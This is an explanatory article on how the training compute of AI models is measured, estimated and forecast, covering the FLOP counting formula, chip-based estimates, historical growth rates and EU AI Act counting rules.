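# Forecasting AI Training Compute and the Uncertainty in FLOP Projections

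## Training compute and why it is forecast

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10^25 operations (3.8e25 for short) for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of July 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates 2.1e25 for OpenAI's GPT-4. In a July 2026 summary, it put xAI's Grok 4 at about 5e26, the largest training run then known.

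The training compute of frontier language models (here, the five largest at a given time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Forecasters estimate how long this growth can last and how large a training run it would produce by 2030. Their estimates differ widely, partly because modest differences in the assumed yearly growth rate compound over several years into large differences in projected compute.

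### What the number counts

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the amount of computation done, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures the speed of a chip or cluster of chips, so a missing "/s" can turn a statement about hardware into a statement about a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that "compute" can also mean a processor's speed or the chips themselves. A company that has "doubled its compute" may therefore have bought chips without training a larger model.

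Most of the operations in a training run come from one repeated calculation. A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. This is the forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter, and it yields a prediction. In training, a backward pass follows, which works out how to adjust each parameter so as to reduce the error in the prediction. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database. The total is therefore about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

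training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those two numbers is 3.8e25 FLOP, the training compute Meta reports.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

Those 15.6 trillion tokens were used in pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. This teaches it grammar, facts and a good deal of code and mathematics, but it does not yet follow instructions. Post-training covers everything after that. For Llama 3.1, Meta fine-tuned the model on example answers and then trained it on pairs of answers in which annotators had marked the better one. Meta avoided more complex reinforcement learning methods because it considered them less stable and harder to scale.

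Other developers have since scaled up those methods. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a software repair, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The compute calculation differs slightly from that for pretraining because the model generates its own training material. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes another 6, according to the approximations in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026).

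The amount of compute that reinforcement learning adds to a training run varies. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, but also cites a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. Continued reinforcement learning kept improving at least one recent model, the larger of two in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), whose score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during this stage. Experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggest that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grows with the total budget, from about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters to about 28% for one of 680 million. Those models are hundreds of times smaller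 than Llama 3.1 405B, so the trend is more useful than the exact percentages. A FLOP figure for pretraining alone covered nearly all the training compute of a 2024 model, but it may omit a substantial part for a 2026 model.

Inference is the running of a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. It draws on the same chips as training but needs only the forward pass. Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8e11 FLOP for each token it generates, so a thousand-token answer takes about 8e14 FLOP, which a single H100 (the Nvidia chip on which Meta trained the model) can in principle perform in under a second. The model would have to generate about 47 trillion tokens for its inference compute to match its pretraining compute. However, training happens once, while inference recurs with every user, and reasoning models increase inference compute by generating long intermediate steps before they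 answer.

### From chips to FLOP

Counting parameters and tokens works for a model whose developer publishes them. A forecaster looking at 2030 has no such model to count, and starts from hardware instead:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds of training

Peak FLOP/s is the speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet. Utilization is the share of that peak which the training run achieves.

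Llama 3.1 405B shows how the pieces fit. In a study from 2024 Epoch AI describes the run as 16,000 H100s working for 72 days. An H100 peaks at about 1e15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that Meta used, and 72 days is 6.2 million seconds. At full speed the cluster would have performed

16,000 × 1e15 × 6.2e6 ≈ 1e26 FLOP.

The run used about 4e25, so utilization was about 40%. Meta's own measurement for the main stage of pretraining, on 16,384 chips, is 41%.

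Losing 60% of the chips' peak performance is normal, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and coordination gets harder as the cluster grows. Meta measured 43% utilization on 8,192 chips, and 38% after it moved to very long passages of text. Epoch's guide gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs. Hardware failures also interrupt training. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, most of them traced to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, but more than 90% of that time was still productive.

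The inputs do not agree exactly even for this unusually well-documented run. The model card on Microsoft's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model. On 16,384 chips, that is 78 days rather than 72, and it implies 35% utilization. Lost time probably explains much of the gap, since 41% utilization during 90% of the hours comes to 37% overall. The chip-hours may also include some work beyond pretraining. A forecaster who multiplies chips by calendar days should therefore use a lower utilization than one who counts only the time training was running.

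Forecasters also have to add up chips of different makes, usually in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines this unit by peak speed on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit, twice its 16-bit rating of 989 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 chip reaches about two thirds of the H100's 8-bit speed, so one H100-equivalent is about 1.5 Trainium2 chips. You, Somala and Edelman (2025) use this conversion in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 94 times as many as Meta's cluster. If all of it worked on one model for 72 days, with the same number format and utilization as Meta's run, it would deliver nearly 4e27 FLOP.

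The H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic speed. Memory and the links between chips also matter, most of all for inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in H100-equivalents had grown 2.6-fold.

### Growth factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude

Sources state growth in three interchangeable ways. A growth factor is the multiple per year, such as 5×. A doubling time is how long compute takes to double, which at 5× a year is about 5.2 months (12 months × log 2 / log 5). An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 5× a year is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, because 10^0.7 is about 5.

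| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Total after four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.49× (chip performance per dollar since 2023) | 21 months | 0.17 | 5× |
| 2.5× (computing power of AI chips sold per quarter) | 9 months | 0.40 | 39× |
| 4× | 6 months | 0.60 | 256× |
| 5× (frontier training compute since 2020) | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 625× |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 0.78 | 1,296× |

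The other two labelled rates, like the one for training compute, come from Epoch's trends page. The 4× and 6× rows show the ends of Epoch's 90% confidence interval for training compute growth. Compounded over four years, the two rates give results that differ by a factor of five.

Orders of magnitude are convenient because they can be added, whereas growth factors must be multiplied. The hardware identity multiplies its inputs, so the growth factor for training compute is the product of the inputs' growth factors. If each year a developer used twice as many chips, each 1.5 times as fast, and trained for 1.2 times as long at constant utilization, its training compute would grow 3.6-fold annually. Errors also multiply, so a forecast that is 1.5 times too high on each of those three inputs is about 3.4 times too high overall.

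### Why compute is worth forecasting

People forecast training compute mainly because it predicts, imperfectly, how well a model will perform. It is also easier to measure than capability. An outsider can estimate FLOP from hardware and training time, whereas capability has no natural unit, and a benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. More models exceed a fixed threshold like this every year. Grok-3, released in February 2025, is the first model above 1e26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data, and Epoch AI extrapolates that there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Forecasts of when AI could automate AI research also use compute as an input, so an error in the compute figure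 leads to an error in the forecast date.

The link to performance rests on scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of many training runs. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along a power law as compute, data or model size increases. A textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), writes the basic form as

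L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is compute (or data, or model size), L∞ is a floor that no amount of scaling removes, and A and α are positive constants fitted to the data. For language models α is often small. With an illustrative α of 0.05, ten times the compute removes only 11% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes a million times the compute. This is why orders of magnitude are the natural scale for the subject: an error of 20% in a FLOP forecast hardly matters to performance.

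Meta used a scaling law to help choose the size of a large model. It trained small models with 6e18 to 1e22 FLOP each, fitted a curve and extended it to 3.8e25 FLOP, which gave a size of 402 billion parameters. Meta built a model with 405 billion. It also forecast that model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, by predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. The forecast was only slightly too low, despite extrapolating across nearly four orders of magnitude. But it covered only one developer's models and methods, and the step from loss to accuracy also used data from Meta's earlier Llama 2 models. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a scaling law as a local empirical fit, because its slope can change between training regimes.

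Reinforcement learning somewhat weakens the link between training compute and capability. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* shows that early results from a reinforcement learning run can predict later ones, but also that different methods level off at different levels of performance, so runs with equal compute may not perform equally well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. Even an accurate forecast of pretraining FLOP is therefore less useful for predicting capability than it was in 2023.

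### Trend, feasibility and choice

A FLOP figure for 2030 can represent what the past trend implies, what is physically feasible, or what developers will choose to do. Forecasts often shift from one of these meanings to another.

If training compute grows 4× a year from 4e25 FLOP in mid-2024, it reaches about 1.6e29 FLOP by mid-2030; at 5× a year, it reaches about 6e29. This extrapolation does not account for whether there will be enough power stations. It also assumes that developers will continue to want larger runs, have the money for them and be able to get the chips, as they have since 2020.

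Epoch's 2024 study examined how electricity, chip manufacturing, training data and unavoidable delays within a training run limit the size of training runs, and concluded that runs of about 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. That is close to what the trend gives at 4× a year, the rate Epoch then estimated, so the figure is easy to misread as a prediction. The study concluded only that the trend could continue. Epoch wrote that actual growth depends on developers' willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, and it did not fully analyze that decision.

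Developers may also use their hardware for something other than a single large training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that it split its compute that year roughly equally between research and development (R&D) and inference. Epoch's earlier work found that most of the 2024 R&D compute went to experiments and other research rather than to final training runs. A million H100-equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at the same time, or one far larger run, and the choice depends on what the company expects to learn and how much money it expects to make.

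## How a model's training compute is estimated

Few developers of leading models now publish how much compute they used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI companies, found them most opaque about training data and training compute, and their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Most figures for recent closed models are therefore outsiders' estimates, many of them from Epoch AI. The quality of an estimate depends on what the developer has disclosed. Outsiders can count operations if they know the model's parameter and token counts, or calculate compute from the hardware if they know the number of chips and the training time. Without either set of figures, they have to infer compute from the model's cost or performance.

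### Counting operations

The formula 6 × parameters × tokens applies to dense models, in which every token passes through every parameter. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which most parameters sit in separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of these blocks. For these models, the formula uses the number of active parameters, the ones a single token passes through. MAI-Thinking-1, a model that Microsoft AI (2026) described in June, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active, so training it takes about 2.1e11 FLOP per token. Using the total parameter count would give 6e12, about 29 times as much. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, also uses active parameters when it compares the training compute of open models.

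The formula is an approximation even for dense models. Epoch AI's guide calculates the training compute of the original 2017 transformer layer by layer. A forward pass takes 3.1e8 FLOP per token, and the forward and backward passes together take three times that. Training covered 7.5 billion tokens, so the total is 7.0e18 FLOP. Applied to the model's 213 million parameters, the formula gives 9.6e18 FLOP, which is 37% more. Nearly all of the gap comes from 62 million parameters in the tables that turn tokens into numbers, because the model looks these up without multiplying by them. Such tables make up a small share of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so the error mostly disappears. The formula also leaves out the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text, which matters more for models trained on very long passages.

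Epoch prefers counting to the hardware method wherever it has the information, because a hardware estimate usually needs a guess about utilization.

### Working from hardware

Llama 3.1 405B, which comes to 3.8e25 FLOP by counting, can also be estimated from the 30.84 million H100-hours on its model card. At the chip's full 16-bit speed, those hours would have yielded

30.84e6 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 9.89e14 FLOP/s ≈ 1.1e26 FLOP

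Someone who didn't know the training run's utilization would apply Epoch's 30–50% range and get 3.3e25 to 5.5e25 FLOP, which includes the counted figure. Meta's utilization figure of 41% gives 4.5e25 FLOP, nearly 20% above the counted figure, probably in large part because the hours on the model card include lost time.

The two methods do not always agree this well. The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to estimate training compute, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how. One example is an unnamed language model, "Model H", with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 H100-hours of training. Assuming 50% utilization, the Commission estimates that training used 6.5e23 FLOP. By the counting formula, a model of that size would need 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, three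 times as many as any other language model in the Commission's list. The Commission gives no token count for Model H, but probably either utilization was far below 50% or the chip-hours also covered other work.

Reinforcement learning makes utilization harder to guess. In an analysis of research and development spending, Epoch AI assumes 15–35% utilization for pretraining but only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating text and so uses chips less efficiently. An estimate that applies a pretraining rate to all of a developer's chip-hours will therefore be too high. Epoch's assumptions also differ for pretraining itself. The midpoint of the range above is 25%, while its database guide uses 40%, so FLOP estimates from the same chip-hours would differ by a factor of 1.6.

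### Working from cost or performance

If only the training cost is known, dividing it by the hourly price of a chip gives the number of chip-hours, which the hardware method then converts to FLOP. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's training compute at 1.1e25 FLOP this way, using prices from the cloud provider Scaleway.

Epoch AI had less evidence for its estimate of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Comments from Anthropic suggested that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and from this Epoch derived 3.4e25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1e25 to 1.0e26. In a separate model of Anthropic's computing capacity, Epoch puts the company's effective price in 2024 at about $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour. At that price, with 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, a dollar buys about 7e17 FLOP, so the central estimate corresponds to about $47 million and the range to roughly $15–140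 million. The top of the range looks high for "a few tens of millions", but Anthropic may have paid less per hour or used its chips more efficiently. It is also unclear from such a brief remark whether the sum covers all of training or only the last run.

When a developer discloses nothing, the remaining evidence is the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to find the compute that matches the model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch estimated 3.6e25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way.

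To test the method, Epoch withheld known models one at a time and estimated each one's training compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6e25 FLOP, reasonably close to the actual 3.8e25. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6e24 FLOP, more than four times the actual 1.0e24.

The method has also become less useful over time. Newer models tend to score higher with the same training compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates how much newer ones used. Epoch declined to estimate the training compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also does not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because part of their performance comes from compute used while answering. Epoch advises leaving estimates made with this method out of any analysis of how compute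 relates to scores, because the method already assumes that compute predicts scores.

### How wide the estimates are

Epoch's database sorts its estimates into three confidence classes, each defined by a 90% confidence interval.

| Class | 90% interval | Interval around an estimate of 1e26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | 3.3e25 to 3e26 |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 1e25 to 1e27 |
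| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | 3.2e24 to 3.1e27 |

An estimate can count as Confident even if the developer did not report utilization, because utilization usually falls between 30% and 50% and assuming a value in that range adds little error. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, falls into the next, less certain class because its developers reported training for one week on one V100 chip but not the number format, which alone could change the result fourfold. Speculative estimates rest mostly on plausible ranges for unreported quantities.

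Epoch does not apply these labels consistently. Its database guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate because the information came second-hand. Its list of models above 1e25 FLOP, which uses somewhat different labels (high-precision, low-precision and speculative), classes the GPT-4 estimate as low-precision. The list gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same label, although the stated range for that estimate extends only about threefold in each direction. The stated basis of an estimate is therefore a better guide to its reliability than its label.

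That mid-2025 list contains 33 models. Nine entries are high-precision, 14 are low-precision and 10 are speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no figure, only a judgement that the model probably exceeded 1e25 FLOP. These eight include OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most capable models of their time.

Epoch estimates Claude Opus 4's training compute at 1.5e26 FLOP, based on a chain of comparisons with other models. The chain starts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which probably took 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4. This is a weak starting point because the estimate comes from benchmark scores. Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up successor, and Opus 4, as a larger model, almost certainly took more compute than 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch concludes that Opus 4 probably used between 5e25 and 2e26 FLOP, and adds that it could be comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.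 However, Epoch's own estimates for those two models are 6.4e25 and 4.6e26 FLOP, a sevenfold difference. The 1.5e26 figure is not an unreasonable guess, but it is much less informative than Llama's 3.8e25.

### Why two honest counts can differ

Two people with full access to a developer's records could still report compute figures that differ by a factor of two, because some sources count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while Epoch counts it as two.

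Number formats cause a similar problem. An H100 performs twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations per second, so an estimate based on chip-hours can be off by up to a factor of two if it assumes the wrong format. Chips that support 4-bit arithmetic run it faster still, which widens the possible error. Counting from parameters and tokens avoids this, since the number of operations does not depend on the format. Epoch and the Commission both count operations in all formats equally, though it is debatable whether less precise operations should count the same. A developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore report up to twice the FLOP from the same chips in the same time.

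Definitions of utilization also differ in whether they include repeated calculations. To save memory, developers often have the chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. A meter on the chip would count the repeated calculations, but the counting formula and the Commission both exclude them.

The largest disagreements are about which activities belong in the total. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, so the choice hardly mattered. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, text generated by other models, and distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs. Epoch's database includes the compute used to train any pretrained model that a developer builds on, but it records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. The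 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *Measuring Training Compute* that compute thresholds need clear standards for what to count.

### Counting rules in European law

The AI Act attaches duties to two compute levels. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 1e23 FLOP as an indicative threshold for classing a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video. The threshold for systemic risk is 1e25 FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that its model will meet it, but may argue that the model is not capable enough to count as a systemic risk.

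The Commission's guidelines define training compute in two ways. For models without systemic risk, they count only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To determine whether a model crosses 1e25 FLOP, the developer has to estimate *cumulative* training compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Counts towards the cumulative total | Need not count |
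| --- | --- |
| All compute that directly updates the parameters, in pretraining or later | Evaluations and safety testing |
| Generating training data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Generating data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing model whose parameters the developer starts from or merges | Training the teacher model in distillation |
| | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
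| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

The rule on discarded samples can change the estimate substantially. Suppose a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains a model of the same size on the best 10. About ten tokens are generated for each one kept, so each kept token takes about 20 FLOP per parameter to generate and another 6 to train on. The cumulative count for this stage is more than four times the compute used to update the parameters.

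Whether generated data is public can matter even more. In an extreme case, Llama 3.1 405B might generate 15 trillion tokens to train a student with 8 billion parameters. Training the student takes 7e23 FLOP, and generating its data takes 1.2e25. The student's total is about 1.3e25 FLOP if the data stays private, which exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, but only 7e23 if the data is publicly accessible. Neither total includes the 3.8e25 FLOP that Meta used to train the teacher.

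Developers may use either the hardware or the counting method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. The two Llama estimates, which differ by nearly 20%, would both meet this standard. A developer that reports 9e24 FLOP could have used 1.17e25 and still be within the margin. An outsider whose estimate is accurate only to within a factor of three could not check the reported figure.

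The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to updating the 1e25 threshold, despite requests from experts and EU governments. California's SB 53 also uses a FLOP threshold. *FLOP around and find out* points out that both laws depend on developers' own reports. It describes an ongoing test of whether an independent verifier could estimate the FLOP of a training run without seeing the code, so far on a machine with two older Nvidia chips.

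### The missing figures of 2026

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public record on 62 AI systems, using evidence up to 12 August 2026, to see how much of it a forecaster can use. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, have a training compute figure. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have none, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample. The audit is a single-author preprint. Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis, so the proportions do not describe all AI models. The compute figures came mainly from Epoch's data, so a closed system can count as having a figure even when that figure was inferred.

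Costa stresses that the gaps are not random, because they depend on who developed a model, when, and whether its parameters are public. Many of the most capable models are closed, so a chart of known training compute may flatten in 2026 simply because the largest runs are missing. Filling the gaps by assuming that each new model was bigger than the last creates the opposite problem, since any continued growth in the chart would then be partly assumed. Epoch's reasoning about Claude Opus 4 already includes an assumption of this kind.

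Uncertainty about a model's training compute affects the estimated growth rate less when the trend covers more years. Suppose the training compute of the largest model at the start of a two-year period is known exactly, that of the largest at the end is known only to within a factor of ten, and the best estimate of growth is 5× a year. The true rate could then be anywhere from 1.6× to 16×. Over six years, the same uncertainty about the last model leaves a range of 3.4× to 7.3×. The missing figures therefore have a limited effect on the estimated trend since 2020, but they make it very hard to tell from model data whether growth has sped up or slowed down since 2024.

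Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is more optimistic. It notes that frontier labs have stopped reporting parameter counts, but holds that training compute "can be estimated independently" and has continued to rise. Estimates for whole companies give this some support. Epoch estimated OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 from its electrical power and separately from its cloud spending, and got 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000. But capacity only sets an upper limit on the size of a training run. If OpenAI had put all 1.74 million H100-equivalents into one run for 100 days, at 16-bit speed and 40% utilization, it would have reached about 6e27 FLOP, twelve times the largest run that Epoch knew of in July 2026. A trend line extended through 2026 therefore relies increasingly on estimates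 of what developers could have trained instead of records of actual training runs.

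## How fast training compute has grown

To measure how fast training compute grows, researchers plot models by release date, put compute on a logarithmic scale and fit a straight line:

log10 C = a + b × t

In the fitted line log₁₀ C = a + bt, C is training compute, t is the date in years, and a and b are constants. Compute grows by a factor of 10^b each year. Published rates for periods since 2010 range from less than 1.5× to more than 10× a year, mainly because researchers fitted the line to different models and periods.

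### Measurements since 2018

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which later studies cite as *AI and Compute*, gave an early estimate in 2018. It covered 15 well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate how much. OpenAI counted operations where it could. Otherwise it worked from chips and training time, usually assuming 33% utilization, and aimed to be correct within a factor of two to three. It found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11× a year. The total increase was 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind system that plays the board game Go. An addendum covering 1959 to 2012 found a doubling time of about two years, close to Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at roughly that rate).

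In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compiled 123 "milestone" models released since 1952. Each model had to advance the state of the art and meet at least one notability criterion, such as having more than 1,000 citations. For models from 2020 onwards, they relied on their own judgement because recent papers are harder to assess. They fitted each trend to 1,000 random resamples of the data, and multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between 0.5 and 2 to account for errors in the estimates.

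Training compute doubled every 21 months until 2010. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months, or grew 4.3× a year, for 72 models of ordinary size. Sevilla and colleagues treated 16 much larger models, starting with a version of AlphaGo in late 2015, as a separate trend with a doubling time of 9.9 months. They first picked out the large models by eye and then chose a statistical cutoff to match. They were not confident that the two groups were distinct.

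In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates. Training compute for notable models grew 4.1× a year from 2010 to May 2024. For models that were among the ten largest when released, it grew 5.3× a year over the whole period, but only 4.2× a year after 2018. Compute for the ten largest language models grew 5.0× a year from mid-2020. Compute for individual companies' top models grew about 5× a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and 7× at Meta. Epoch AI summarized the overall growth as 4–5× a year and recommended that range as a baseline for forecasts.

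The paper also checks its range of 4× to 5× growth a year by extrapolating from GPT-3, which took 3e23 FLOP to train in May 2020. Growth of 4× a year gives 1e25 FLOP by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and 5× gives 3e25. GPT-4's training compute is estimated at 2e25 FLOP, which is between the two.

Epoch AI's current figure for growth in training compute, 5× a year, covers only the five largest language models. Its separate fit to 428 notable models of all kinds, released between 2010 and September 2025, gives 4.7× a year, although the headline figure on the same page is 4.4×.

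| Models in the fit | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 well-known, compute-heavy systems | 2012–2018 | about 11× | 3.4 months | 2018 |
| 72 milestone models of ordinary size | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months | 2022 |
| 16 unusually large models | late 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months | 2022 |
| All notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7–4.6×) | 5.9 months | 2024 |
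| Ten largest at release | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× (3.6–4.9×) | 5.8 months | 2024 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0× (3.1–7.3×) | 5.2 months | 2024 |
| Five largest language models | since 2020 | 5× (4–6×) | 5.2 months | current |

The brackets show 90% intervals. Epoch AI also states that compute among the top five has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5× a year, that growth would take 5.7 years, so the trend seems to include few or no models from 2026.

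### Why the rates differ

A single system can change the estimated growth rate considerably. OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero implies about 1.5e23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, but Epoch AI's table lists 6.5e20, over 200 times less. The lower figure probably excludes the simulated games that produced the training data, which took most of the system's compute. Between the two systems, compute grew about 12× a year by OpenAI's count and 4.2× a year by Epoch's.

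The higher count for AlphaGo Zero also makes growth in compute over the next few years look flat. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov, whose analysis Sevilla and colleagues discuss, argued that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years, because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. On the newer figures, GPT-3 used nearly 480 times as much.

However, growth before 2018 was fast even without AlphaGo Zero. GNMT, a Google translation system from 2016, used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet did four years earlier, which is growth of 11× a year. Growth from GNMT to GPT-3 was only 2.9× a year. When Epoch AI tested whether the trend for the ten largest models had changed, a line with a bend fitted better than a straight one in every resample. The bend falls between October 2016 and August 2019. One possible explanation is that early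 deep learning experiments used far less hardware than was available, so developers could scale up quickly by adding chips to small clusters. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to get. Epoch is not confident in this explanation, but it fits the GNMT comparison.

Language models went through a similar change a little later, because they started far below the largest systems in other fields. OpenAI's GPT-1 took 1.8e19 FLOP in 2018 and GPT-3 took 3.1e23 in 2020, an increase of about 130× a year. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the rate was 4.5× a year. A line fitted to all notable language models since 2017 covers both periods and gives 9.5× a year, but that rate mostly reflects a one-time catch-up with the largest systems in other fields.

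Fits to all notable models measure how fast training compute grows for a typical notable model, which can differ from the growth rate for the largest ones. In 2023 alone, notable models ranged from PeptideBERT, a small biology model trained with 4.9e16 FLOP, to Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5.0e25 FLOP, a factor of about a billion. With such a wide spread, compute growth in the largest runs could speed up or slow down for a while without changing the overall fit much.

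Estimates from short periods are also imprecise. For notable models released after February 2022, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.4× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5× to 11.8×. With only two years of data, both much slower growth and growth as fast as OpenAI's 2018 estimate remained plausible.

The growth rates since 2018 or 2020, which lie between 4× and 5× a year, are the most relevant for forecasting the largest training runs of 2030. The 3.4-month doubling time describes a period when developers could still multiply their compute by moving from a few chips to a modest cluster.

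### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI has broken down the growth in training compute since 2018 by fitting separate trends to the number of chips in a training run, the length of the run and the speed of each chip. It used the models that had the most training compute when they were released.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Approximate share of growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
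| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Length of run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

The shares use logarithms because the three factors multiply. Over six years, these rates would give a developer 23 times as many chips, each eight times as fast, running 13 times as long.

The three rates multiply to about 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× that Epoch measured directly for training compute. They differ because developers disclose different details for different models, so each trend is based on a different sample. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3× a year. Utilization may also have contributed a little. It rose about 1.1× a year across the 22 models with an estimate, but Epoch left it out because the sample was small.

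The table's ranking is less certain than it looks because the ranges for chip numbers and run length overlap. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* says larger clusters are only "likely" the most significant driver. Among the top five models, however, chip numbers account for a bigger share, about 48%.

A longer comparison, from AlexNet to GPT-4, also suggests that adding chips contributed most to the growth in training compute. AlexNet trained on two graphics chips for five to six days. GPT-4 trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. That is 12,500 times as many chips running about 17 times as long. Epoch's estimates of the two models' training compute differ by a factor of 45 million, so the remaining factor of about 200 must come mostly from faster chips.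 In this comparison, adding chips accounts for more than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and longer runs account for about a sixth.

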